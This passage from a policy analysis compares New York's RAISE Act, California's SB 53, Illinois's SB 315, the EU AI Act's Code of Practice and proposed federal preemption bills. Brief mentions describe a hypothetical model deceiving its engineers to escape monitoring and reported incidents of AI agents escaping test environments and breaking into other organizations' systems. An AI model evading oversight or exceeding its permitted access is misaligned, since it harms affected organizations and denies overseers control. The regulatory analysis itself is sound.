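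The rewrite also strengthened the law in several ways. It added the public report on each model and the summaries of risk from internal use, halved the number of casualties at which a risk counts as catastrophic, and imposed duties on smaller frontier developers. The December text punished only knowingly false statements by developers, whereas the March text covers any materially false or misleading statement unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith.

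### What New York kept and added

New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline despite strong efforts to extend it to as many as 15 days, closer to California's rule (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). According to Infobae, the new office, DIGIT, says that the 24-hour emergency notice does not replace the 72-hour report, so a developer facing an imminent danger has to file both.

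New York did accept California's definition of what a developer must report, which takes away much of the benefit of a short deadline. Under the December text, the developer in the earlier example of stolen weights would have had to report the theft to the state within 72 hours if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if it had hurt nobody. Adopting California's wording removed that duty, so New York copied a mistake that its own earlier text had avoided.

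The registration duty has no counterpart in SB 53. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it and everyone who did in the previous five years. The threshold is 50% for a publicly traded company, so its list will often be empty or include only a parent company. The office publishes the names of the developers that have filed.

Large developers also pay for the office that supervises them. The New York State Senate text divides the office's costs among them in "pro rata shares" but does not specify the basis for the shares. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies registered, an equal split would be $2 million each, while a split by revenue could put most of the bill on one or two of them.

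The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. SB 53 has neither limit. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the territorial limit could help the Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, which lets courts strike down state laws that interfere too much with trade between states.

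DIGIT's power to add reporting requirements has the most potential of the additions. The Act gives follow-up information after an incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office as examples, but does not limit DIGIT to these. DIGIT could therefore try to require reports of thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone, restoring part of what the legislature removed. Developers would probably object that the legislature had considered that duty and decided against it.

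Davis Wright Tremaine expects the Department of Financial Services to be an ambitious regulator because the department has led on cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. But its experience is with banks and insurers, and judging whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen takes different skills.

### The office before its start date

Hochul proposed DIGIT in her State of the State address, which Tech:NYC (2026), a technology industry group, welcomed on 13 January. On 21 September, a little over three months before the law takes effect, she announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that more full-time employees would join in the following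 weeks and months.

The office has since opened its registration portal and published guidance. Large developers must send their internal-use summaries within 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to National Law Review, so the summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. The Act authorizes rules "as needed" but doesn't require any, so the statutory duties begin on 1 January whether or not the office has issued rules.

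On 10 November, Hochul opened a research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* says that more than 80 scientists will contribute, but that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. That is a serious limit, since companies may redact trade secrets and security details from a published framework. The December text would have let state officials read nearly all of the framework. DIGIT has the power to have frameworks sent to it, and might regain some of that access if it can require unredacted copies.

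### Alignment or retreat

Hochul presented the result as proof that states can act together. Her press release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, calls it a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states while the federal government lags behind. Tech:NYC (2025) also approved, saying that matching California reduces the patchwork of rules for companies operating in several states.

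The matching definitions support this account, though it is incomplete. Hochul signed the amendment six months after Newsom signed SB 53, and the states needed no agreement with each other and no help from Congress. But New York's change depended on the governor's veto threat and on a procedure for rewriting a bill that both houses had already passed. Governors in other states may not have such a procedure.

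Others saw the rewrite as a retreat. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the California law the weaker of the two, but credits legislators with winning back some measures that went beyond it. A week before the signing, a group of parents wrote to Hochul supporting the June bill and accusing some of the largest AI companies of lobbying aggressively against even basic safety requirements (Tech Oversight, 2025). One of Transformer's anonymous sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would turn it into a ceiling.

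The parents' letter is limited evidence that industry pressure caused the changes. The parents were campaigning for the bill, so their letter mainly shows that its supporters believed they faced heavy lobbying. Berman and Oberfield are more useful because they are practicing lawyers describing the negotiations rather than campaigners. They write that technology companies and other interested parties led Hochul to temper the legislature's approach. But they don't name the companies, and their account of the failed push for a 15-day deadline shows that industry did not get everything it wanted.

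The case for White House influence is weaker. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the Act. A governor who wanted to please him would have vetoed it, and Berman and Oberfield call her signature an apparent act of defiance. The order may have made her more comfortable with language California had already enacted, since two states with the same law are harder to single out, but this is a guess about her motives. Her stated reason was that the bill lacked specificity.

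Both accounts of the result can be true, because the same edit aligned New York's law with California's and weakened it. California had already enacted its text and had no reason to reopen it, so New York made all the changes. New York kept or added faster reporting, a registration form, a fee and a regulator whose role can expand. A company can meet all the current duties without changing which models it releases. The rewrite is therefore decent evidence that states can agree on disclosure, but it does little to show that they can agree on limits to what companies may do.

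### Illinois and the states after it

Illinois, the next state to legislate, went further than SB 53, which suggests that California's law has not become a ceiling. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, combines California's definitions with New York's deadline and penalties and adds an annual independent audit.

Audits had been proposed before Illinois adopted one. Bores's original bill included an audit, and a working group on AI policy in California had recommended independent assessment, according to MultiState, but neither New York nor California enacted the idea. In January 2026, MultiState predicted that safety advocates would try to add audits to the existing laws. Six months later, Illinois included one in a new law. Bores had called New York's law the strongest AI transparency law in the country when Hochul signed it, but the audit arguably makes Illinois's law stronger.

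SB 315 is also evidence against the idea that White House pressure keeps state laws weak. Illinois enacted it seven months after the executive order, and after the administration had asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI development. But the audit will not begin until 2028, so Congress has more than a year to preempt it first.

On other points, the shared text does seem to have limited how far Illinois went. Illinois did not restore the ban on releasing dangerous models, and its law still does not cover thefts of model weights that have hurt nobody. An audit is easy to add to a disclosure law because it checks whether a company kept its promises. A release ban would have required Illinois to decide how much risk is too much, which no state has settled. Covering those thefts would have been much easier, since it only required deleting a few words. Illinois probably left the definitions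 alone because it wanted its law to match its neighbors'.

The Future of Privacy Forum noted after New York's December signing that Michigan was also considering similar bills. The separate Illinois bill that would accept European safety rules departs entirely from the text the three states share.

New York may be the next to depart from that text. In September, Hochul said her government was considering additions to the RAISE Act, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). One would require kill switches, which isolate or shut down an advanced model in an emergency if it acts out of control. SB 53 has no such requirement, and a developer could not meet it by filing another document.

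## Clauses that let federal compliance count under state law

The frontier AI statutes in California, New York and Illinois all add to a developer's duties under other laws, so obeying one law does not by default excuse a developer from obeying another. Each statute makes an exception for a developer that meets a federal standard the state has approved. These exceptions are narrow, and they have no practical effect yet because no state appears to have approved a standard.

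### California's procedure

The exception in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must contain a standard for reporting critical safety incidents that is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
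2. A developer that wants to use the designated standard declares this to the office.
3. The state then deems the developer compliant with SB 53's section on incident reporting, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the regulation. The office must revoke it if the federal text no longer passes the test in step 1.

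Suppose a federal agency requires reports within 72 hours, California designates that rule, and a large developer declares that it will follow the federal rule. On a Monday, the developer's engineers discover that a model has been deceiving them to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the developer reports this to the federal agency on Wednesday, it also complies with California's reporting rule.

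If the developer instead reports on Friday, it misses the federal deadline and therefore violates California law, even though California's own 15-day deadline is more than a week away. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The declaration replaced the developer's 15-day deadline with a 72-hour one and spared it only from filing a short form. A cautious company might prefer to skip the declaration and send its federal report to California as well.

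The developer can withdraw its declaration, and the statute sets no notice period. But nothing in the text suggests that withdrawal would erase an earlier violation.

SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent". If a federal standard covered more incidents than California's but allowed 20 days to report them, the office would have to decide whether the wider coverage made up for the longer deadline. The answer could also differ between states, because a federal deadline of 15 days would match California's but would probably be too slow for New York and Illinois.

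### What the exception leaves out

California's exception covers only the section on incident reporting, because the enacted wording is limited to "this section". A developer that uses the exception must still publish a framework and transparency reports and send the state its summaries of risk from internal use, since those duties are in a different section. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the law passed, describes the designated federal text as one that meets the standards of "this bill", which could suggest that the exception covers the whole law.

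Only federal standards qualify. OpenAI asked California in 2025 for a broader form of equivalence, but under the enacted text, following the EU's Code of Practice does not count as compliance, regardless of which outside standards the EU accepts. A general federal rule on cyber incidents would probably not qualify either. The 2022 federal statute, which has a similar exception, aims to protect critical infrastructure rather than to manage catastrophic risk from AI models.

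The exception could also leave California with less information. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to the state, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the state a copy of their federal reports. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If every developer used a federal standard, the office might have only reports from the public to summarize.

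California may have accepted this risk to encourage a national system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the clause "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting". Accepting the risk would be reasonable if the federal agency investigated incidents competently and warned the states about them. But SB 53 does not make information sharing a condition of designation, so the office would have to consider it when deciding whether to designate.

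### How New York and Illinois differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Mandatory, on the agency's website |
| What the federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| What the developer is deemed to comply with | The section on incident reporting | The 72-hour report and 24-hour notice | The Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard |
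| Copies of federal reports for the state | No | Yes, at the same time | No |
| Effect of missing the federal standard | Violation of state law | Violation of state law | Violation of state law |
| If the standard stops qualifying | The office must revoke the regulation | The office must revoke the regulation | The agency must update its guidance |

The New York State Senate text solves the problem of lost information by requiring developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. The exception therefore saves developers very little work in New York, because they still have to send DIGIT a document, though they no longer have to write it to New York's specifications.

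The copying rule covers "any critical safety incident reports required by such federal standards", so it might give New York reports that its own law doesn't require. For example, a developer relying on the FRONTIER Act might have to send DIGIT its report of a theft of model weights even if the theft hurt nobody. The developer could object that New York's narrower definition of "critical safety incident" also limits the copying rule, and the text supports both readings.

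California left the gap in the states' definition deliberately. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, one of several changes to address opponents' concerns.

New York's exception also applies only to the existing reporting duty. If DIGIT used its rulemaking power to require a follow-up report after each incident, a developer relying on a federal standard would probably have to file that report too. However, DIGIT can choose to share incident reports with other government bodies, so it could warn California about an incident that California would otherwise miss.

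The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes Illinois's exception as broader than California's and New York's because it extends beyond incident reporting. To qualify, however, a federal standard must also match Illinois's requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits. If it falls short on any of these, it doesn't count at all. A federal rule that fully covered incident reports but didn't require audits could therefore count in California and New York, but the developer would still have to file its incident reports in Illinois.

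It is unclear how much of the Illinois law the exception covers. The Illinois General Assembly text deems a developer compliant with "this Act" to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Morrison Foerster reads this more narrowly, as compliance with the "corresponding requirements" of the Act. If a qualifying federal law did not protect employees who report dangers, a developer might argue on the broad reading that it no longer had to follow Illinois's rules against retaliation. Morrison Foerster's reading is more plausible, because a developer can meet a federal standard on audits without protecting its staff. But it would require the developer and the state to compare the two laws duty by duty.

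The Illinois agency "shall" designate one or more federal texts, while the agencies in California and New York "may" do so. But the Illinois Act sets no deadline, and the agency cannot designate a federal standard until one exists.

### Whether any state has approved a standard

California probably hasn't designated a federal standard, since there is no obvious candidate. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) doesn't mention one on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to a working portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries. That is weak evidence on its own, because the state would designate a standard by regulation and might not announce it on that page. New York and Illinois are even less likely to have designated one, because their laws take effect only in January 2027.

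### Would current federal measures qualify?

Several federal measures deal with the same models as the state laws. The table applies the states' tests to four of them.

| Measure | Federal law, regulation or guidance? | Equivalent incident reporting? | Audits that would satisfy Illinois? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably not | No, they concern testing | No |
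| Executive order of June 2026 | Arguably | Only if an agency adds a reporting standard | Only if an agency adds them |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Probably not | Not on its reported terms | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Yes | Very likely | Probably, with gaps |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a Commerce Department office that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. This testing can reveal a dangerous capability before release, which arguably does more for safety than a report after an accident. But an agreement with one company is not a law or regulation, and calling it a guidance document would be a stretch. It also doesn't set a general standard for reporting incidents. The separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly that would accept European safety rules would also give credit for certain agreements with federal agencies.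 The bill lists these agreements separately, which suggests that a state wanting to accept them should say so.

The executive order of June 2026 concerns early government access to models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the federal regime as voluntary and notes that the order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute makes a model subject to the regime. Early access is different from incident reporting. Unless a federal agency also sets a deadline for incident reports and defines what counts as an incident, states have no federal reporting rules to compare with their own.

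The compute threshold could also lead a state to refuse to treat the federal and state regimes as equivalent. If the director set it at 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model used 3×10^26 would have to report under state law but would fall outside the federal regime.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but does not require companies to report incidents to the government, so it would fail the incident-reporting part of Illinois's test. The auditor might help with another part, but the state would need to know what the auditor examines.

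The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that looks likely to qualify under the California and New York clauses. Its reporting deadline and its definition of a reportable incident are at least as strict as those in the two states' laws, and it is plainly intended to manage catastrophic risk.

Illinois's test would be harder to meet because it requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, while the federal annual audit would check only whether a developer follows its framework. Illinois would also require an audit of the established company in the earlier example, which has $2 billion in annual revenue, but the federal bill would not. The Illinois agency could still designate the Act and treat such a company as compliant only where the federal rules apply to it, or it could decide that the audit requirements are not substantially equivalent.

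A later federal decision could also undo a designation. If the Under Secretary of Commerce raised the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold far enough to exclude several current frontier models, California's office might have to revoke its regulation, and developers that relied on the Act would have to report to the state again.

As introduced, though, the Act would displace much of the state law on these subjects, so the exceptions would have little effect. They would matter more if Congress set minimum requirements and left equal or stricter state duties in force. A developer would then owe both federal and state reports on the same incident, and the exceptions could remove that duplication.

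A guidance document may be the quickest way to create a qualifying standard, because the state clauses accept one and it doesn't need a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department could publish a few pages that copy the states' definition of an incident, set a 72-hour reporting deadline and name an office to receive the reports. California and New York could then designate the document. Illinois could do so only if the document also covered audits and catastrophic risk more generally.

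### Can a state enforce federal guidance?

Using federal guidance raises a legal doubt because it is normally not binding, so agencies may write it loosely. An agency might, for instance, advise developers to report serious incidents "promptly". If California designated that guidance, a developer that reported after four days could face a penalty of up to $1 million over the meaning of "promptly", a word the agency never intended a court to enforce.

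Federal guidance binds a developer only if it volunteers, and the penalty comes from state law, so the guidance remains voluntary for everyone else. The designation test also gives the state a reason to reject vague guidance, since it is hard to show that a deadline of "promptly" is at least as strict as 15 days.

A second doubt concerns delegation. Courts in some states have held that a legislature may adopt an existing federal text but not whatever a federal body writes later, because that would hand over the state's power to make law. If California designated a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline and the federal agency later extended it to 60 days, the developer could claim to comply with California law by meeting a deadline that no California official had approved, at least until the office revoked its regulation.

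This objection is much weaker against these clauses than it would be against a law that automatically made all future federal rules binding in the state. State officials choose which federal texts to accept, and they may accept only those that match the legislature's own standard. California and New York must revoke a designation that no longer qualifies. No developer has to use the federal standard.

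California and New York could weaken it further by designating a specific dated version of a federal text. The 60-day deadline in the example would then have no effect under state law until officials had reviewed it. But the state would need a new regulation after every federal amendment, even a harmless one, and developers might have to follow two versions of the same rule in the meantime. Illinois could act faster by updating its website, but a designation made that way, without formal rulemaking, might be easier to challenge as an improper use of the agency's power.

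Losing such a case would do limited damage in California or New York. In both states, the rest of the statute stays in force if a court strikes down one provision, so developers would have to report to the state in the ordinary way.

### Matching definitions and blocking local rules

SB 53 also has a process for bringing its definitions closer to federal law. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal guidance. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

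In *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026. The department must also consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies to it, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can check them.

The review could matter more as models grow. Crowell & Moring report that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will probably be well behind the best models of their time. More efficient training could also let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out. The department can therefore recommend a definition based on what models can do.

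If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the department would have to consider recommending the Act's test for large developers, which combines revenue with AI spending. The department could reasonably decline, because adopting that test would exclude the company with $2 billion in revenue, and SB 53 is meant to cover well-resourced developers.

An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but late amendments replaced that power with recommendations from the department. The department's review also doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so even if a federal law required developers to report every theft of model weights, the department would have no duty to recommend that California do the same.

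The late amendments also added SB 53's bar on new local ordinances, which prevents a developer from facing different rules in San Francisco and Los Angeles. A city could still regulate, for example, how its own departments use chatbots. New York's amended law, unlike those of California and Illinois, has no clause against local rules, so New York City could try to add its own reporting duties.

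## What the EU accepts as proof of compliance

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, by meeting a harmonised European standard once one exists, or by other means that the Commission finds adequate. These options apply both to the duties that Article 53 sets for all such providers and to those that Article 55 adds for providers whose models pose systemic risk. The Act doesn't treat compliance with any American law as proof of compliance with its own rules. A provider could use a filing made for California or New York as evidence under the third option, but the Commission doesn't have to accept it.

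### The Code, a standard or other means

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the Code adequately covers both articles, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A signatory can therefore point to the Code when the Commission asks how it complies. In *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm AKD expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. The Commission must also take into account commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

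However, signing a code does not create a legal presumption that the company complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, says that codes have "limited legal effect" for this reason.

A harmonised standard has a stronger effect. Under the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, a model that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request.

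Suppose a standard specified how to test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and a developer ran the tests as specified. The Commission would have to presume that the developer had met its duty to evaluate that risk, unless it had evidence to the contrary. A signatory that ran the same tests under the Code would have a good argument that it had met the duty, but the Commission would not have to presume so. If the standard covered only testing, following it would prove nothing about the developer's cybersecurity.

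Developers can't use this method yet. The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, but the standards now in development focus on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission must request further standards, also for high-risk systems.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems, and a developer can be certified against it. Under the AI Act, the certificate would create a presumption of compliance only if a European standards body adopted the standard at the Commission's request and the Commission published a reference to it.

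The Commission could also write common specifications itself if the standards bodies failed to deliver standards. Article 41 gives these specifications the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard (Springlex, 2024), although the European Commission describes that presumption as "unique to harmonised standards".

Under *Article 55, EU AI Act*, a company that uses neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The same article lets companies rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. Read literally, the article would then require signatories to switch to the standard or defend the Code as an alternative.

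The Digital Omnibus postponed many duties for high-risk systems and left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged, but it amended Article 56, which governs codes of practice. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal act that made it generally valid across the EU. It now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, but this mismatch probably makes no difference because, according to the Omnibus, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

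Breaking a safety commitment has different consequences in California and the EU. If a large developer promises in its framework to test every new model for thirty days but stops after ten, it violates SB 53. A signatory that did the same in the EU would break the Code, which is voluntary. The Commission could fine the company only for breaching the Act, and would have to show that ten days of testing did not satisfy Article 55. The broken promise would make this easier to show, since the company could no longer cite the Code as proof that it had tested properly.

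### What a developer could reuse from California

The table below compares SB 53 with the Code's safety and security chapter, based mainly on a comparison by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The last column estimates how much of a developer's work to comply with SB 53 would also count toward complying with the Code.

| Subject | SB 53 | Code of Practice | Reusable in Brussels? |
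|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public; describes the developer's approach to ten topics | Full version goes to the AI Office; must explain how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable | Mostly |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and serious crimes by a model acting on its own | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Yes, except for manipulation |
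| Report on each model | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Confidential report that also describes the model's architecture and justifies accepting its risks | As a first draft |
| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses how far outsiders took part | Required for new models, with exceptions; at least every six months for the most capable | Only if the developer already uses outside evaluators |
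| Security | Developer describes how it protects model weights | Developer sets a security goal that covers at least non-state attackers and insiders | Partly |
| Incidents | Short report | Deadlines by type of harm, regular updates and a root cause analysis | The basic facts |
| Internal use | Regular risk summaries to the state | No separate filing | Useful as background |
| Employees who report dangers | Protection from retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | Annual notice of the company's policy; a separate EU directive protects workers | Partly |

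The framework carries over best. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that the US and the EU largely agree on how developers should manage frontier models and disagree mainly on which models and harms to cover. It attributes the agreement to the same companies, academics and civil society groups working on many of the texts. For example, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair for the EU Code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that Governor Newsom commissioned. A developer with a good California framework would probably need to add to it for the EU rather than start again. A New York framework might need fewer additions, since New York requires more detail than California does.

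The model report is a bigger addition. If tests showed that a new model gave novices moderate help with growing a virus, SB 53 would require a large developer to summarize that result and follow its own framework. The Code would also require the developer to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, a judgment that California leaves to the developer.

Outside evaluation may be the hardest requirement to meet at short notice. METR notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. Evaluators may also need access to a version with few safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. A developer that planned a US-only release and decided a week beforehand to include Europe could reuse its documents but might have to delay the European launch by several weeks for testing.

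Companies whose largest model falls between the European and American compute thresholds would have no California framework to reuse. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted around fifteen models in that range in May 2026. The real number is probably higher, since many developers don't disclose their training compute.

Developers can't always reuse their EU documents to comply with California's SB 53, because those documents may be confidential. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of the framework and model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 requires developers to make its documents public, so a confidential EU filing doesn't meet its requirements.

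### Foreign rules and foreign testers

The AI Act does not let the Commission declare another country's rules for general-purpose models equivalent to the EU's, although it can do so in finance and data protection. The closest provision is Article 39 of the *EU AI Act*, which lets the EU authorize testing bodies in countries with which it has an agreement to act as notified bodies, the organizations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale.

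Under an Article 39 agreement, a laboratory in Texas could certify an AI-based medical device for sale in Europe, but it would have to apply European requirements. The article therefore covers recognition of foreign testers, not of foreign rules such as SB 53. Such an agreement also wouldn't help frontier developers, because general-purpose models don't need a notified body's approval.

The EU is more willing to accept equivalence between its own laws. The European Parliament and Council text lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties for high-risk products where another EU product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and duties. The Omnibus also treats certain high-risk systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. These provisions are precedents for a deemed-compliance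 clause, but neither applies to foreign laws or to general-purpose models.

Sharing information would be easier than recognizing foreign rules. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The Commission could pass an incident report to a US federal agency this way, though it is less clear whether a state office would qualify.

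Full recognition would probably require an amendment to the Act or an international agreement. An agreement would be difficult now because the federal government has no frontier AI statute for the EU to recognize, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides, had already published a joint roadmap on AI terminology, standards and ways to measure risk in December 2022, but it didn't commit either side to accept the other's compliance checks. Similar work could still make recognition easier later, for instance if both sides agreed on what "loss of control" means.

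### Whether American law accepts European compliance

None of the three enacted state laws treats compliance with the AI Act or the Code as sufficient. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company uses national and international standards. A developer could help satisfy that requirement by writing that it follows the Code's security commitments, but it would still have to meet every other requirement in the statute.

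The separate Illinois bill that would accept European safety rules would give the Code more legal weight in Illinois than it has in the EU, where following it does not create a presumption of compliance. Illinois officials would also struggle to check whether a developer was keeping its commitments, because the most informative documents are confidential.

European rules could enter state law if a federal agency copied the Code's reporting rules into guidance and a state then designated that guidance. But the Code allows ten days to report a death, which would probably be too slow for New York and Illinois. It also has no general equivalent of the states' 24-hour notice for imminent danger, so even California might refuse to designate the guidance.

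### The Commission's first information requests

In late August 2026, within weeks of receiving its enforcement powers, the Commission sent its first formal information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

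These requests can lead to a formal investigation, and if the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it. The Commission is therefore unlikely to accept a California filing without further questions.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission now wants to know how many incidents there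 were and which took place in Europe.

These cases show a limit to relying on American filings. California counts loss of control only when it leads to death or injury, so a break-in that damaged only computer systems might never have produced a state report for the Commission to accept. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Aligned reporting rules would not help with an incident the developer failed to notice.

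Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. According to CSIS, however, the Act requires developers to evaluate their models but lets them do so internally, and the requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code. If the Commission applies Virkkunen's reading, companies that haven't signed the Code will also have to hire outside evaluators or persuade the Commission that their own testing is just as good.

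## Federal bills: a minimum standard or a replacement for state law

Congress has not enacted a law on how far states may regulate frontier AI, but its members have proposed at least five different approaches since 2025. The first would have barred state AI laws for ten years. The latest would override only state rules that protect the public less than federal law does.

### From a ten-year moratorium to a three-year freeze

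In 2025, supporters of preemption put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast recounts. The moratorium would not have replaced state laws with federal safety rules, so a developer freed from state law would not have had to give anyone in the US a framework or an incident report. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

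Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much milder draft in March 2026. It would reportedly override only state laws that conflict with federal law. That would add little to ordinary conflict preemption and leave most state duties in place.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that fell between a minimum standard and a full replacement for state law. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment.

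That line is hard to draw for frontier safety laws. A framework covers both how a company builds a model and when it releases one, and a critical safety incident can happen months after release. New York could have argued that its incident rule concerned deployed models and so survived. But Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The office also said the draft would reach a California law on training-data summaries and parts of another on watermarking.

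In return, federal law would have required the largest developers to publish frameworks and undergo audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these duties would have expired after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. A developer that wanted to extend the freeze on state laws would therefore have had a reason to support renewing the federal duties too.

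The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, called any attempt to tie the states' hands unacceptable. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said that state lawmakers had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes both.

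Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on 16 June that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their worry is reasonable because the line between development and deployment is blurred.

Not all critics opposed federal rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

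### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

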